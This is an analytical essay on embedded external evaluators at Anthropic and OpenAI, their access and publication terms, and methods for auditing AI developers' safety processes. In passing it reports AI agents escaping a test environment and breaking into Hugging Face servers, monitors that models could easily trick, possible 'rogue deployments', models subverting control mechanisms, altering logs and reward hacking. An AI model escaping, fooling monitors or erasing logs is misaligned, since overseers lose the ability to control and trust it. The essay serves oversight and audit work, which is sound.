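In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed bringing outside evaluators into the AI laboratories themselves. Such an "embedded evaluator" works inside the company for a period, with access close to that of an employee. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had given METR this kind of access, as part of a system with three tiers. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a syndicated Reuters story, describes them:

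- Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can still require redactions, which the evaluators may challenge in public.
- The highest tier adds employee-like access, with publication rights similar to those of the middle tier.

METR is so far the only evaluator in the highest tier. Six of its employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

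Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices, but it can require redactions in a few narrowly defined categories, including customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly what kind of material Anthropic removed and whether it thinks the removal was justified, without revealing the material.

Accounts differ on whether METR can see such material. NDTV says it "will remain off limits", while CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, an earlier version of the Reuters story, says only that Anthropic may redact material in the same areas. The difference matters most for architecture. Some designs would let a model do more of its reasoning in internal numbers instead of readable text, which makes the model harder to monitor. An evaluator who hasn't seen the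 design may not know to ask about this, but one who has can take it into account even if the details are never published.

SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and it has published a pilot review of the previous report. A favorable review from this tier deserves less weight, because readers can't know whether the company would have approved an unfavorable one. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after the review.

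An inspector can have access and still have a conflict of interest. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work directly. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work. Anthropic and Accenture have also run a joint business group since they announced a partnership in December 2025. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant commercial business with the laboratories they assess, and this arrangement plainly doesn't meet that standard.

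Anthropic's opening position was more restrictive than the terms METR got. Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had since become more open. Evaluators can apparently win better terms by holding out, though this is easier for a well-known nonprofit than for a firm that needs the contract.

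### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November 2026 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying they receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needs. These include model checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different stages of training), source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with the researchers and engineers responsible.

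METR is to look for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. METR can sample checkpoints, records of the model's behavior and monitoring records from that run, and it sets its own priorities within the agreed limits. OpenAI has also "preliminarily agreed" to a second assessment, in which METR would examine the monitors.

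Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will examine whether OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations are good enough to detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task properly. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of access unusually clearly. Transluce's staff, whom OpenAI must approve, will have access to a handful of models for six weeks from early December, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the models' raw reasoning, selected evaluations and a large number of transcripts. They can ask for more during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether they get it.

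Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and workspace. Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI sees it in advance and can ask Transluce to redact intellectual property and other non-public information. The agreement also bars Transluce from publishing results about internal-only models. This is a serious restriction, since a company may use a model internally long before it releases anything similar. The full findings will at least go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, whose members have some authority over the company. Transluce can also take disagreements about access or redactions to that committee.

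Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer, has a different role. Its researchers will help monitor and debug training runs. OpenAI says the main audience is its own researchers, although Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and that seems right. The arrangement gives Goodfire the same conflict of interest as an auditor who also does consulting for the client.

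All four assignments concern how models behave and whether OpenAI's tests and monitors would detect misbehavior. They supply some of the evidence a governance audit uses, namely model evaluations and information about some internal controls. OpenAI's list of resources doesn't include board minutes or release approvals, so the assessors may find a dangerous model without being able to tell who approved its use and why. METR's role at Anthropic comes closer to a governance audit because it covers the company's practices as well as its models.

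### Apollo's terms

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces that a team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months. The team wants to know whether models attempt "subversion", meaning that they work against the mechanisms that keep them or their successors aligned and under control. Apollo will test four claims:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert these mechanisms.
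- Strong evaluations and red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to provoke bad behavior, do not bring subversion out.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- The reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

These claims need different evidence. Apollo can try to provoke subversion with its own experiments if it has a model and enough computing power, but it has to see what OpenAI rewarded to judge the incentives in training. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which also relays TechCrunch's reporting, says that Apollo will get relevant code and datasets, training-run results with the rewards and any available reasoning traces, and the ability to query intermediate checkpoints.

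The claim about internal use is the hardest to support because it requires showing that something never happened. OpenAI's list of materials for the first stage of the work includes behaviors that its monitors flagged. To check this claim, Apollo would also need a good sample of what the monitors did not flag, since most subversion by a model that was good at it would go unflagged.

Access covers only the agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavorable. Apollo plans to publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information from them, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask for redactions merely because a conclusion is unfavorable.

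That principle is sound but will be hard to enforce because, according to Reuters' sources, information a company considers crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to how risky a model is. For example, the details of a training method that taught a model to hide its mistakes would be both embarrassing and commercially valuable. OpenAI could honestly cite the commercial reason for withholding them, and an outsider could not tell whether it had withheld them for that reason or to avoid embarrassment.

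Mowshowitz quotes a further rule that Apollo can't publish information from a discussion with an OpenAI employee unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. For instance, if an engineer mentioned that a monitor had been switched off for a week, Apollo could ask OpenAI to confirm it in writing or look for the gap in the monitoring records. If OpenAI declined and the records were outside the agreed scope, Apollo couldn't publish the engineer's account, but it could report that OpenAI had declined an attestation and explain how this limited its conclusions.

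The rule is reasonable in that employees misremember things and repeat rumours, and a formal statement commits the company in a way that a casual remark does not. But staff interviews are most valuable when they contradict the official account, and in those cases the rule gives the company a say over whether the public hears them. Asking for an attestation may also reveal who talked, particularly if only three people knew about the monitor.

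Apollo's safeguard is "meta-transparency", its term for the right to explain publicly the conditions and limitations of its work. It describes OpenAI's agreement to this as an essential part of the pilot. Apollo will list the questions it couldn't assess and say how redactions affect both its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them. Readers will then know how far to discount a favorable finding, although they still won't have the missing evidence.

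Four months is generous by recent standards. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they initially got two days on site and eventually six. They had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered significantly less reliable than human researchers. Access to every document is in practice little better than a summary if inspectors don't have time to read them.

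### METR's proposal and the September pledge

On 14 October, the day before Anthropic's announcement, METR published the terms it thinks evaluators should have. It wants developers to let evaluators interview staff privately, publish promptly, and be open about redactions and limits on their access. It would also like evaluators of unreleased models to have access to code and infrastructure, including the training code, comparable to that of an employee who studies similar questions. The table compares these terms with what evaluators have obtained.

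| Term | METR's proposal | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systems and records | Comparable to an employee's on similar work | Roughly that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams | Agreed claims, models and periods | A handful of models, selected evaluations, many transcripts |
| Talking to staff | Private interviews | Anthropic encourages staff to share | Staff whom OpenAI authorises; others through OpenAI | Researchers whom OpenAI approves |
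| Publication | Timely | No prior approval | Two reports; employees' statements only if attested or independently established | Own report, but nothing on internal-only models |
| Redactions | Evaluator discloses them | Narrow categories, which METR may dispute publicly | Confidential information, including evidence | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Disclosing limits | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, including every request and OpenAI's answer |

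Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes close to the proposal. Its weakest part may be the interviews. A company can come to encourage staff less to talk to auditors when managers change or a finding embarrasses someone, so giving auditors a written right to speak with staff in private would be safer.

OpenAI's agreements are further away, and the company acknowledges as much for METR. According to Mother Jones, it said in a footnote that METR's assessment would be "less expansive" than the one METR had outlined. (Mother Jones discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI.)

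The gap is politically awkward because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR story, quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, who says that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees at all. None can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive.

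OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It said assessors can ask to speak with employees who aren't on the approved list, and can get statements from OpenAI about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads its frontier assurance work, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI also presents the programme as supporting its commitments under the White House Accord, which calls for independent assessment of safety controls but not for employee-like access.

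The critics are right about the September pledge. Transluce says that its access "is not comparable to" an employee's, and it has no obvious reason to understate that access. The lack of standards is a real difficulty but only a partial excuse, since METR had published detailed terms a month earlier and Anthropic already had six evaluators working under similar ones. Mowshowitz takes a similar view, but welcomes the choice of assessors and points out that nobody forced OpenAI to do any of this. The pilots may also expand. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow theirs with a more complete assessment in early 2027, though they haven't settled the details.

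Narrow access can lead to false conclusions about a company even when every assessor does excellent work. Brundage and colleagues warn of "abstraction errors", in which auditors examine one part of a company and treat the result as a judgment of the whole. OpenAI has given each of its four assessors a different part to examine. If all four reports are favorable, a reader could conclude that the company is safe, even though no assessor had enough access to judge that.

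Companies also have good reasons not to give outsiders full access. Each evaluator with a company laptop is another person a thief could bribe or hack, and a leaked training method could help a less careful competitor catch up. But a company can address much of this with background checks and secure rooms. OpenAI already does part of this by having assessors work on its premises. Neither concern is a reason to stop evaluators from talking to employees in private.

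### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

An evaluator's access to staff also depends on whether staff feel safe talking. On 1 October 2026, while still negotiating with its assessors, OpenAI said it had fired three researchers. Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang all worked on safety or alignment. The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* quotes the company's statement that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures".

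Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes a Wall Street Journal report citing people familiar with the matter, who said the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data* says the early reports identified neither the organisation nor the information. Korbak named METR. He had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation, and he wrote that the company told him verbally that it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR. He also wrote that "talking to METR was my job", and that nobody told him what he had done wrong or put anything in writing.

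The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) gives the researchers' accounts. Balesni said OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as a hint that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. In a letter to OpenAI's leadership, also covered in Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, the researchers say he took care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Korbak believes he was really fired because he had warned for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Wang said the message to remaining staff was that anyone who worked closely with outside safety groups could be next.

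OpenAI rejects this. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces a note of 9 October in which the company's research leaders said that the investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the letter described. They said the decisions had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, and that the company forgives mistakes made in good faith. They did not say what the breach was, because they generally keep employment matters private.

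Outsiders can't settle this on the public evidence. The researchers know what their managers told them but not necessarily why OpenAI acted, and OpenAI has published none of its investigation's findings. Both accounts could be partly true, if the three broke a rule that managers would have overlooked in less troublesome employees. Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. OpenAI's announcement six weeks later of the new work with METR counts against that fear, although the terms were narrower than METR had proposed.

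Whoever is right, an OpenAI engineer who meets an assessor today has reason to be careful about what they say. A written rule about what staff may share with evaluators, and how, would protect employees as well as secrets and make later accusations much easier to check.

### Clauses to settle before the work begins

Inspectors lose most of their bargaining power once they have announced the partnership, so they should settle the main terms first. The following list combines the better terms from these agreements with protections that the disputes suggest are missing:

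- The company gives the inspectors an index of its relevant records, and the inspectors choose what to read. They can draw their own random samples from logs, and can see release approvals, board minutes and government contracts, with separate arrangements for anything classified.
- Inspectors may interview any willing employee in private, without telling the company who spoke to them. The company tells staff in writing what they may share and promises not to punish anyone who follows those instructions.
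- The agreed period starts when the inspectors' accounts and equipment work, not when the contract begins. They can extend it if they find something serious or if the company is slow to answer.
- The company may redact only material in a short, closed list of categories, and must give a reason each time. Inspectors can dispute a redaction in public, and a board committee or regulator receives the full text.
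- Inspectors publish without the company's consent. The company gets a fixed period in which to correct factual errors, after which the report comes out whether or not it has replied. If a model is secret, the inspectors may still publish their conclusion about the risk it poses.
- The report lists every request that the company refused or only partly met, the reason it gave and the conclusions affected.

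## Checking the safety process

Inspectors have few examples to follow when checking a developer's safety process. Outside checks of AI developers have mostly covered particular models or technical claims. Gomez, Buick and colleagues noted in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) that there is little evidence of anyone checking a whole company's controls or its compliance with its own safety framework.

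The procedure comes mostly from ordinary auditing. Inspectors collect the company's commitments, turn each one into a statement they can check, list the decisions it governs, and draw a sample. They then trace the evidence behind each sampled decision, interview the people involved, and grade every departure from the rules.

### Turning promises into checkable statements

A developer also makes promises outside its safety framework, including in the system cards it publishes with new models, its risk reports, its testimony to legislators and its contracts with customers. Inspectors need every dated version of each document because they have to judge a decision by the rules in force when it was made. For example, Anthropic removed a commitment to pause development from its policy in February 2026, so a decision made that January has to meet a different standard from one made in March.

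Some promises are easier to check than others. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes Anthropic's commitment to publish a risk report every three to six months, which an inspector can check by looking at the publication dates. The same policy commits Anthropic to "work towards a practice of" seeking comprehensive public reviews from outsiders. Two honest inspectors could disagree about whether Anthropic had done that, since the phrase sets no deadline or minimum.

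Inspectors should write down what each promise means before they look at the evidence. For example, they might take a promise to "test models for biological risks before deployment" to mean that every model used outside the testing team this year had a signed report on biological risks before that use began, and that the report covered the same version of the model. If the company objects that "deployment" meant only public release, the inspectors should check both readings and report both results. If they can't find a fair, checkable reading, they should say so and not count the promise as kept.

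A company could also keep every promise and still be unsafe because the promises were weak. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to define their own criteria as well as validate the company's chosen approach. Auditors would then judge separately whether the company kept a promise and whether the promise was adequate. The Illinois audit requires only the first judgment.

### Listing the decisions and drawing a sample

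An inspector who began with a developer's public releases would miss many of its decisions, because there are only a few releases each year. The developer also decides when to let staff use a new model, give its AI agents wider permissions, switch off a safeguard for a particular customer or close an incident. Anthropic, for example, had three unreleased models whose training finished between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* (2026).

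There may be thousands of these smaller decisions, so inspectors have to sample them. If a share *p* of all decisions broke the rules, the probability that a random sample of *n* decisions contains no violations is about (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If 5 percent broke the rules, inspectors who sample 59 decisions have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one violation, because 0.95⁵⁹ is about 0.05. If only 1 percent broke the rules, that chance falls to about 45 percent, and inspectors would need a sample of about 300 to raise it to 95 percent, as in the earlier example of the transcripts.

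A sample of 59 decisions with no violations is good evidence that violations aren't common, but weak evidence that they are rare. A single bad decision could release a dangerous model, so it is better to examine every major release and every decision to start using a new model internally, and to sample only the routine decisions.

The formula assumes a very long list. When the list is short, a sample of the same size is somewhat more likely to catch a violation. If 10 of 200 decisions broke the rules, a sample of 59 will include at least one of them about 97 percent of the time. If the inspectors find violations, the sample gives only a rough idea of how many others there are. With three violations in a sample of 59, the estimated rate is 5 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be from 1 to 14 percent.

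This arithmetic doesn't help with decisions that are missing from the list. If a company's records of 400 decisions are in perfect order, but managers approved another 20 in a private chat, inspectors could read all 400 files without finding anything wrong. They should build their own list from records that the company keeps for other reasons, such as logs of which models ran on its machines, changes to access permissions, and computing bills. They can pick, say, 25 models from the machine logs, look for the approval of each one, and treat any missing approval as a finding in itself.

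Even an AI developer's machine logs need some checking, because the models may be able to alter them. METR warned in October 2026 that AI systems could cover up evidence of their own misbehavior, and argued that companies should treat the tools that record agents' actions as security-critical. An inspector should at least ask which agents can write to or delete the logs.

### Tracing one release

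For each major release, the inspectors try to reconstruct what happened from documents written at the time. The table lists what they would expect to find.

| Step | Document to ask for | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Set the danger threshold | Dated version of the safety framework | Someone loosened the threshold after early results came in |
| Plan the tests | Plan naming the model version and the result that would count as dangerous | Testers chose the cut-off after seeing the scores |
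| Run the tests | Raw logs and a signed test report | The company released a different version from the one it tested |
| Judge the results | Memo comparing the results with the threshold, including any dissent | The final memo is more reassuring than the draft, with no new evidence |
| Check the safeguards | Results from tests on the live system | Testers tried only one of the ways people can reach the model |
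| Approve the release | Signed decision with its date and conditions | The approval is dated before the test report |
| Release the model | Deployment log | People were using the model before the approval |
| Inform the board | Board paper and minutes | The paper leaves out a reservation in the test report |

Suppose a company released a model on 20 May. The vice-president in charge signed the approval on 11 May, but the test report is dated 14 May. She appears to have approved the release without any evidence, but there could be an innocent explanation. The testers may have finished on 9 May, briefed her the next day and written the report later. Or she may have approved the release on condition that the remaining results were acceptable.

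The inspectors can check either account. If there was a briefing, there should be slides or a calendar entry, and the results she saw should match the ones in the report. If the approval was conditional, the condition should be in writing, and somebody should have confirmed before 20 May that the model met it. If the company can't produce any of this evidence, the inspectors should conclude that the tests played no part in the approval.

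Inspectors should also check each file's creation date, not only the date typed on it. An approval form dated 15 May but created on 2 June, a week after the inspectors announced their visit, is much worse than a late form that shows its true date.

Inspectors should read the documents before the interviews, so that they can ask about particular dates and messages. They should speak separately to the tester, the manager who approved the release and the engineer who carried it out, and ask each what test result would have stopped the release. If the tester names a score and the manager can't think of one, the threshold probably had little influence on the decision.

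### Whether a control works on paper and in practice

Auditors distinguish between the design of a control and its operation. A control is well designed if following it would prevent or catch the problem. It operates well if people follow it every time it applies. Inspectors have to test the two separately, because a company can fail at either one. For example, a rule that the head of safety must sign every release form is badly designed if she gets the form after the launch. A rule that gives her the results a week before the launch is better designed, but it fails in operation if the company skips it whenever a competitor releases something.

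Anthropic uses filters to block conversations that could help someone make a biological weapon, but The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters never covered a large body of traffic. An inspector who read the description of the filters, or tested them through the public product, could have concluded that they worked. To catch the problem, an inspector would need to list every route to the model (customers, employees, contractors, automated agents) and test the filters on each one.

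Gomez and colleagues likewise argue for testing controls in live operation, for instance to see whether logging captures the interactions that matter. Inspectors can also attack the controls, as METR staff have done at two companies. They spent three weeks on a subset of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal agents and, with a colleague from Redwood Research, three weeks on OpenAI's. METR reported in March and October 2026 that they had found new vulnerabilities at both. Such a test can reveal a design flaw that paperwork would not show, but it won't show whether anybody reads the alerts.

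To check whether the safety process works, auditors need to look at incidents. They can take a sample of alerts and find out who saw each one, how long that took, who decided it was harmless and on what evidence, and whether anyone fixed the cause. The sample should include alerts that staff closed within minutes, because a team with too many alerts will start closing them unread.

Auditors should also examine exceptions to the safety rules. Every company sometimes has to waive its own rules, and a written waiver with a reason, an owner and an expiry date is a sign of a healthy process. Waivers that never expire are a bad sign, and so is a company's claim that it has never granted one, since staff are probably granting them informally.

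### Thresholds, vetoes and the board

All the later steps depend on the danger threshold, so inspectors need to know who can change it. Anthropic has rewritten its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. It used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people trying to build them, and now covers AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. According to The Next Web, the company acknowledges that its models may significantly help relevant threat actors but judges that they don't meet the new threshold.

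There may be a good reason for the change. "Significantly help" is so vague that a textbook might qualify. But a company that rewrites a threshold when its models are getting close to it has a conflict of interest, and the public can't tell from the new wording why it did so. An inspector could check who proposed the change, what test results they had seen by then, whether anyone in the company objected, and whether a model that passes the new threshold would have failed the old one.

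The best evidence that somebody has the authority to delay a release is that they have delayed one. Inspectors should ask for the most recent case and find out what happened next, including whether the person who caused the delay still has their job. If there has never been a delay, they can ask who would have to agree to one and whether the chief executive could overrule it. An organisation chart is not much use here, since it shows who reports to whom but not whose view prevails in a disagreement just before a launch.

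Pay and promotion can undermine a veto without anyone changing the rules. If the product team's bonuses depend on launch dates while the safety team gets nothing for finding a problem, most of the pressure will be to launch. The inspectors should read the bonus rules and recent promotion cases, and ask the safety staff in private what they think happens to people who slow things down.

Finally, inspectors should compare what the board received with what the testers wrote. A test report may be summarized several times before it reaches the directors, and each author has a reason to make it shorter and slightly more positive. Minutes that record only that the board "noted" a paper don't show that anyone questioned it. Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees can elect some of the company's directors. The trust can request an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports, but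 had not done so for the August 2026 report, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Inspectors should ask the trustees why, because they may have been satisfied without a review or may never have seriously considered requesting one.

### Grading each departure

The inspectors have to grade the problems they find by severity, so that readers don't give a missing signature the same weight as a release without any tests. METR's reviews of Anthropic use a scale that would work well with small changes. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the main conclusion. A significant issue creates real uncertainty about a claim but doesn't change the main conclusion, while a critical issue probably does.

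METR uses these grades for flaws in an argument. When a company departs from a rule, inspectors should also record how often it happened and whether the cause was a mistake, a badly designed rule or a deliberate choice. Ten late signatures by the same manager are a different problem from ten by different people. The grade should depend on what people knew at the time, so releasing an untested model is a failure of the process even if the model turns out to be harmless.

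### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports since October 2025. In these reports, the company argues that a particular risk from its models is low, and METR judges whether the evidence supports that argument. This is narrower than a governance audit because METR starts from the argument the company chose to make.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covers the risk that Claude Opus 4 or 4.1 would act on its own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. Anthropic called this risk very low but not negligible, and METR agreed. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR read the unredacted text and got answers to more than two dozen questions. It found the evidence generally clear, though more analysis would help in some places.

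The review that METR published in May 2026 was much more critical. It concerned Anthropic's claim that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development in any field. Opus 4.6 scored too high on most of the company's autonomy tests for them to be informative, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes several problems with it:

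- The lowest answer on offer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who thought the chance was 45 percent and one who thought it was zero would have ticked the same box.
- The survey's opening told employees that it was a main input for ruling the danger level in or out, and a heading asked about capabilities "we don't expect to see".
- Five employees at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant, but didn't do the same for people whose answers implied less risk.

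METR graded the missing low options as a significant issue, and the wording, follow-up and small sample as minor ones. If Anthropic had drawn 16 researchers at random and all had said no, up to about 17 percent of its researchers could still have disagreed, at 95 percent confidence.

Anthropic also presented the result incorrectly. It wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. METR (2026) graded this as a significant issue in its original review. It expected Anthropic to correct the text, so it wrote an updated version that left the issue out, then published both and recommended reading the original. Publishing both was sensible because readers of the updated version alone would not have learned that the company's first account of its main evidence was wrong.

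METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but judged that the evidence in the report didn't establish it. METR was persuaded mostly by other evidence, including its own tests and the model's months of public use without credible reports of it automating a risky field of science. That is a reasonable way to judge how dangerous the model is, but a governance auditor would have to be harsher, because Anthropic didn't have those months of public use to go on when it decided to release the model.

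The review had limits. METR saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations and did not judge whether Anthropic was right to leave non-public evidence out of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it did not, and it made no redactions. The review took from 6 March to 8 May, which is too slow to influence the release of the model it covers.

### The dispute over the acceleration threshold

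Anthropic had argued that its models couldn't fully automate AI research. In its May review, METR also objected that the models could make research dangerously fast long before they could fully automate it. If AI systems ran all the experiments while people still chose the direction, progress could become very fast.

Anthropic has set a threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one, as Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems). By then, Anthropic plans to have stronger security and to monitor everything that happens in its AI development. In its August risk report, the company said it had not reached that point and invited METR to examine the claim.

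METR worked on this from 12 August to 29 October, using data on training, computing power and unreleased models, as well as interviews with staff. It concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-defined tasks, and that AI probably accounted for about 80 percent of the speed-up. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the estimate very uncertain, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. In informal polls, staff estimated that the newest model made them up to 12 times faster. METR treated this as very weak evidence, and it also had doubts about the earlier survey.

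In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic seems to have crossed the threshold. This doesn't prove that the August claim was false, because that report covered events up to 15 July and METR's figure is for October. METR also acknowledges that its index uses tasks that are easy to check, which could exaggerate the real improvement.

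The dispute exposes a flaw in the design of the threshold. If the best estimate is 2 and the range runs from 1.3 to 3, a company can honestly say it hasn't been shown to have crossed the threshold, and a critic can honestly say it probably has. An inspector should check whether the company decided in advance which measurement counts, who makes the judgment, and what happens when the range includes the threshold. For a danger this serious, it would be safer to act when the upper end of the range crosses the threshold, or at the latest when the best estimate does.

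Readers can't check much of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most useful. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepts that this makes the work harder to verify. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argues that the details are commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. That is a fair concern, but the redactions mean that the public has to trust METR's judgment on the most important part, as METR admits.

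### Reviews of internal agents and biological risks

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) also examined Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together, assessing the risk from AI agents that the companies use internally. The concern was a "rogue deployment", in which agents run on a company's computers outside its control and pursue goals of their own.

METR concluded that models at all four companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start a minimal version of this. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), David Rein tested the defences inside Anthropic and found agents with very broad permissions, cloud jobs that no monitor covered, and monitors that a model could easily trick. He also found the models very bad at key parts of the process, so they couldn't do meaningful damage yet.

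The controls had failures of both design and coverage, and the companies were relying on their models' lack of ability to make up for them. This will become less reliable as the models improve. The assessment covered only the month from 16 February to 16 March, so it doesn't apply to later models. METR stated that, apart from exceptions marked in the text, the companies had not redacted anything important to its conclusions, so readers can check more of this report than of the November one. The report doesn't establish who at each company accepted the risk, or whether they knew about the gaps, which a governance audit would investigate next.

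Reviewing biological risks requires different experts. METR did not review the two sections on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's February report, and it says it lacks the expertise to judge whether AI research is a good early indicator of danger in such fields. SecureBio's pilot review of an Anthropic risk report helps fill that gap. SecureBio says it discloses which model configurations it could access and states publicly when it thinks the access was insufficient. It sometimes takes money from companies to cover its costs and discloses this, but it never accepts payment that depends on the results. These are good rules for a specialist reviewer, though the pilot belonged to the tier in which Anthropic has to approve publication.

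### What an internal audit department adds

An internal audit department is there all year, while outside inspectors visit for a few weeks or months, and in principle it can see everything. It checks whether the company's governance, risk management and controls work, and reports to the board rather than to the managers it examines. Gomez and colleagues note that such departments are standard in banks, listed companies and public institutions. The White House Accord now calls for a similar team at each signatory.

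The head of the department, usually called the chief audit executive, proposes a plan of what to examine over the coming months, based on the company's most serious risks, and the board approves it. The auditors then do much the same work as outside inspectors, and report each problem to the board with a grade, the managers' response and a date for fixing it. A well-run board also meets the chief audit executive without the managers present, and asks about overdue fixes.

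Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major model releases come about every 110 days, so an annual audit could come after three of them. An internal team is there all year and can review a release the week it happens, while people still remember why they made their decisions. Letting employees read sensitive documents is also less of a security risk for the company than letting outsiders read them.

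Internal auditors are still company employees, which can compromise their independence. They may own shares in the company, and their careers can depend on people whose work they criticise. Gomez and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Jonas Schuett, add that independence is especially hard to preserve in fast-moving companies that their founders still lead. Reporting directly to the board doesn't help much if the founder dominates it. The findings also normally stay inside the company, so an internal audit can't reassure outsiders on its own.

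To reduce the problem, independent directors rather than the chief executive should appoint the chief audit executive, set their pay and have the sole power to dismiss them. The company can also bring in outside specialists to work under the chief audit executive, which Gomez and colleagues think gives the audit department more credibility while letting the company limit who sees its most sensitive information. It could hire an outside firm to do all the work, but it would then lose some of the benefit of having auditors who know the company.

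Outside inspectors should check the internal audit department's work before relying on it. They could take ten of the releases it examined, repeat the work from the original documents and see whether they reach the same grades. They should also ask for a list of every problem the internal auditors reported in the past two years and what managers did about each one. If the same serious finding appears in four successive reports to the board and nobody has fixed it, the directors are at fault rather than the auditors.

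## Checking security

Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's filters or monitoring, however thoroughly the developer tested it. Inspectors therefore need to find out how strong an attacker the developer could stop, and whether its protection covers every copy of the weights.

### What needs protecting, and from whom

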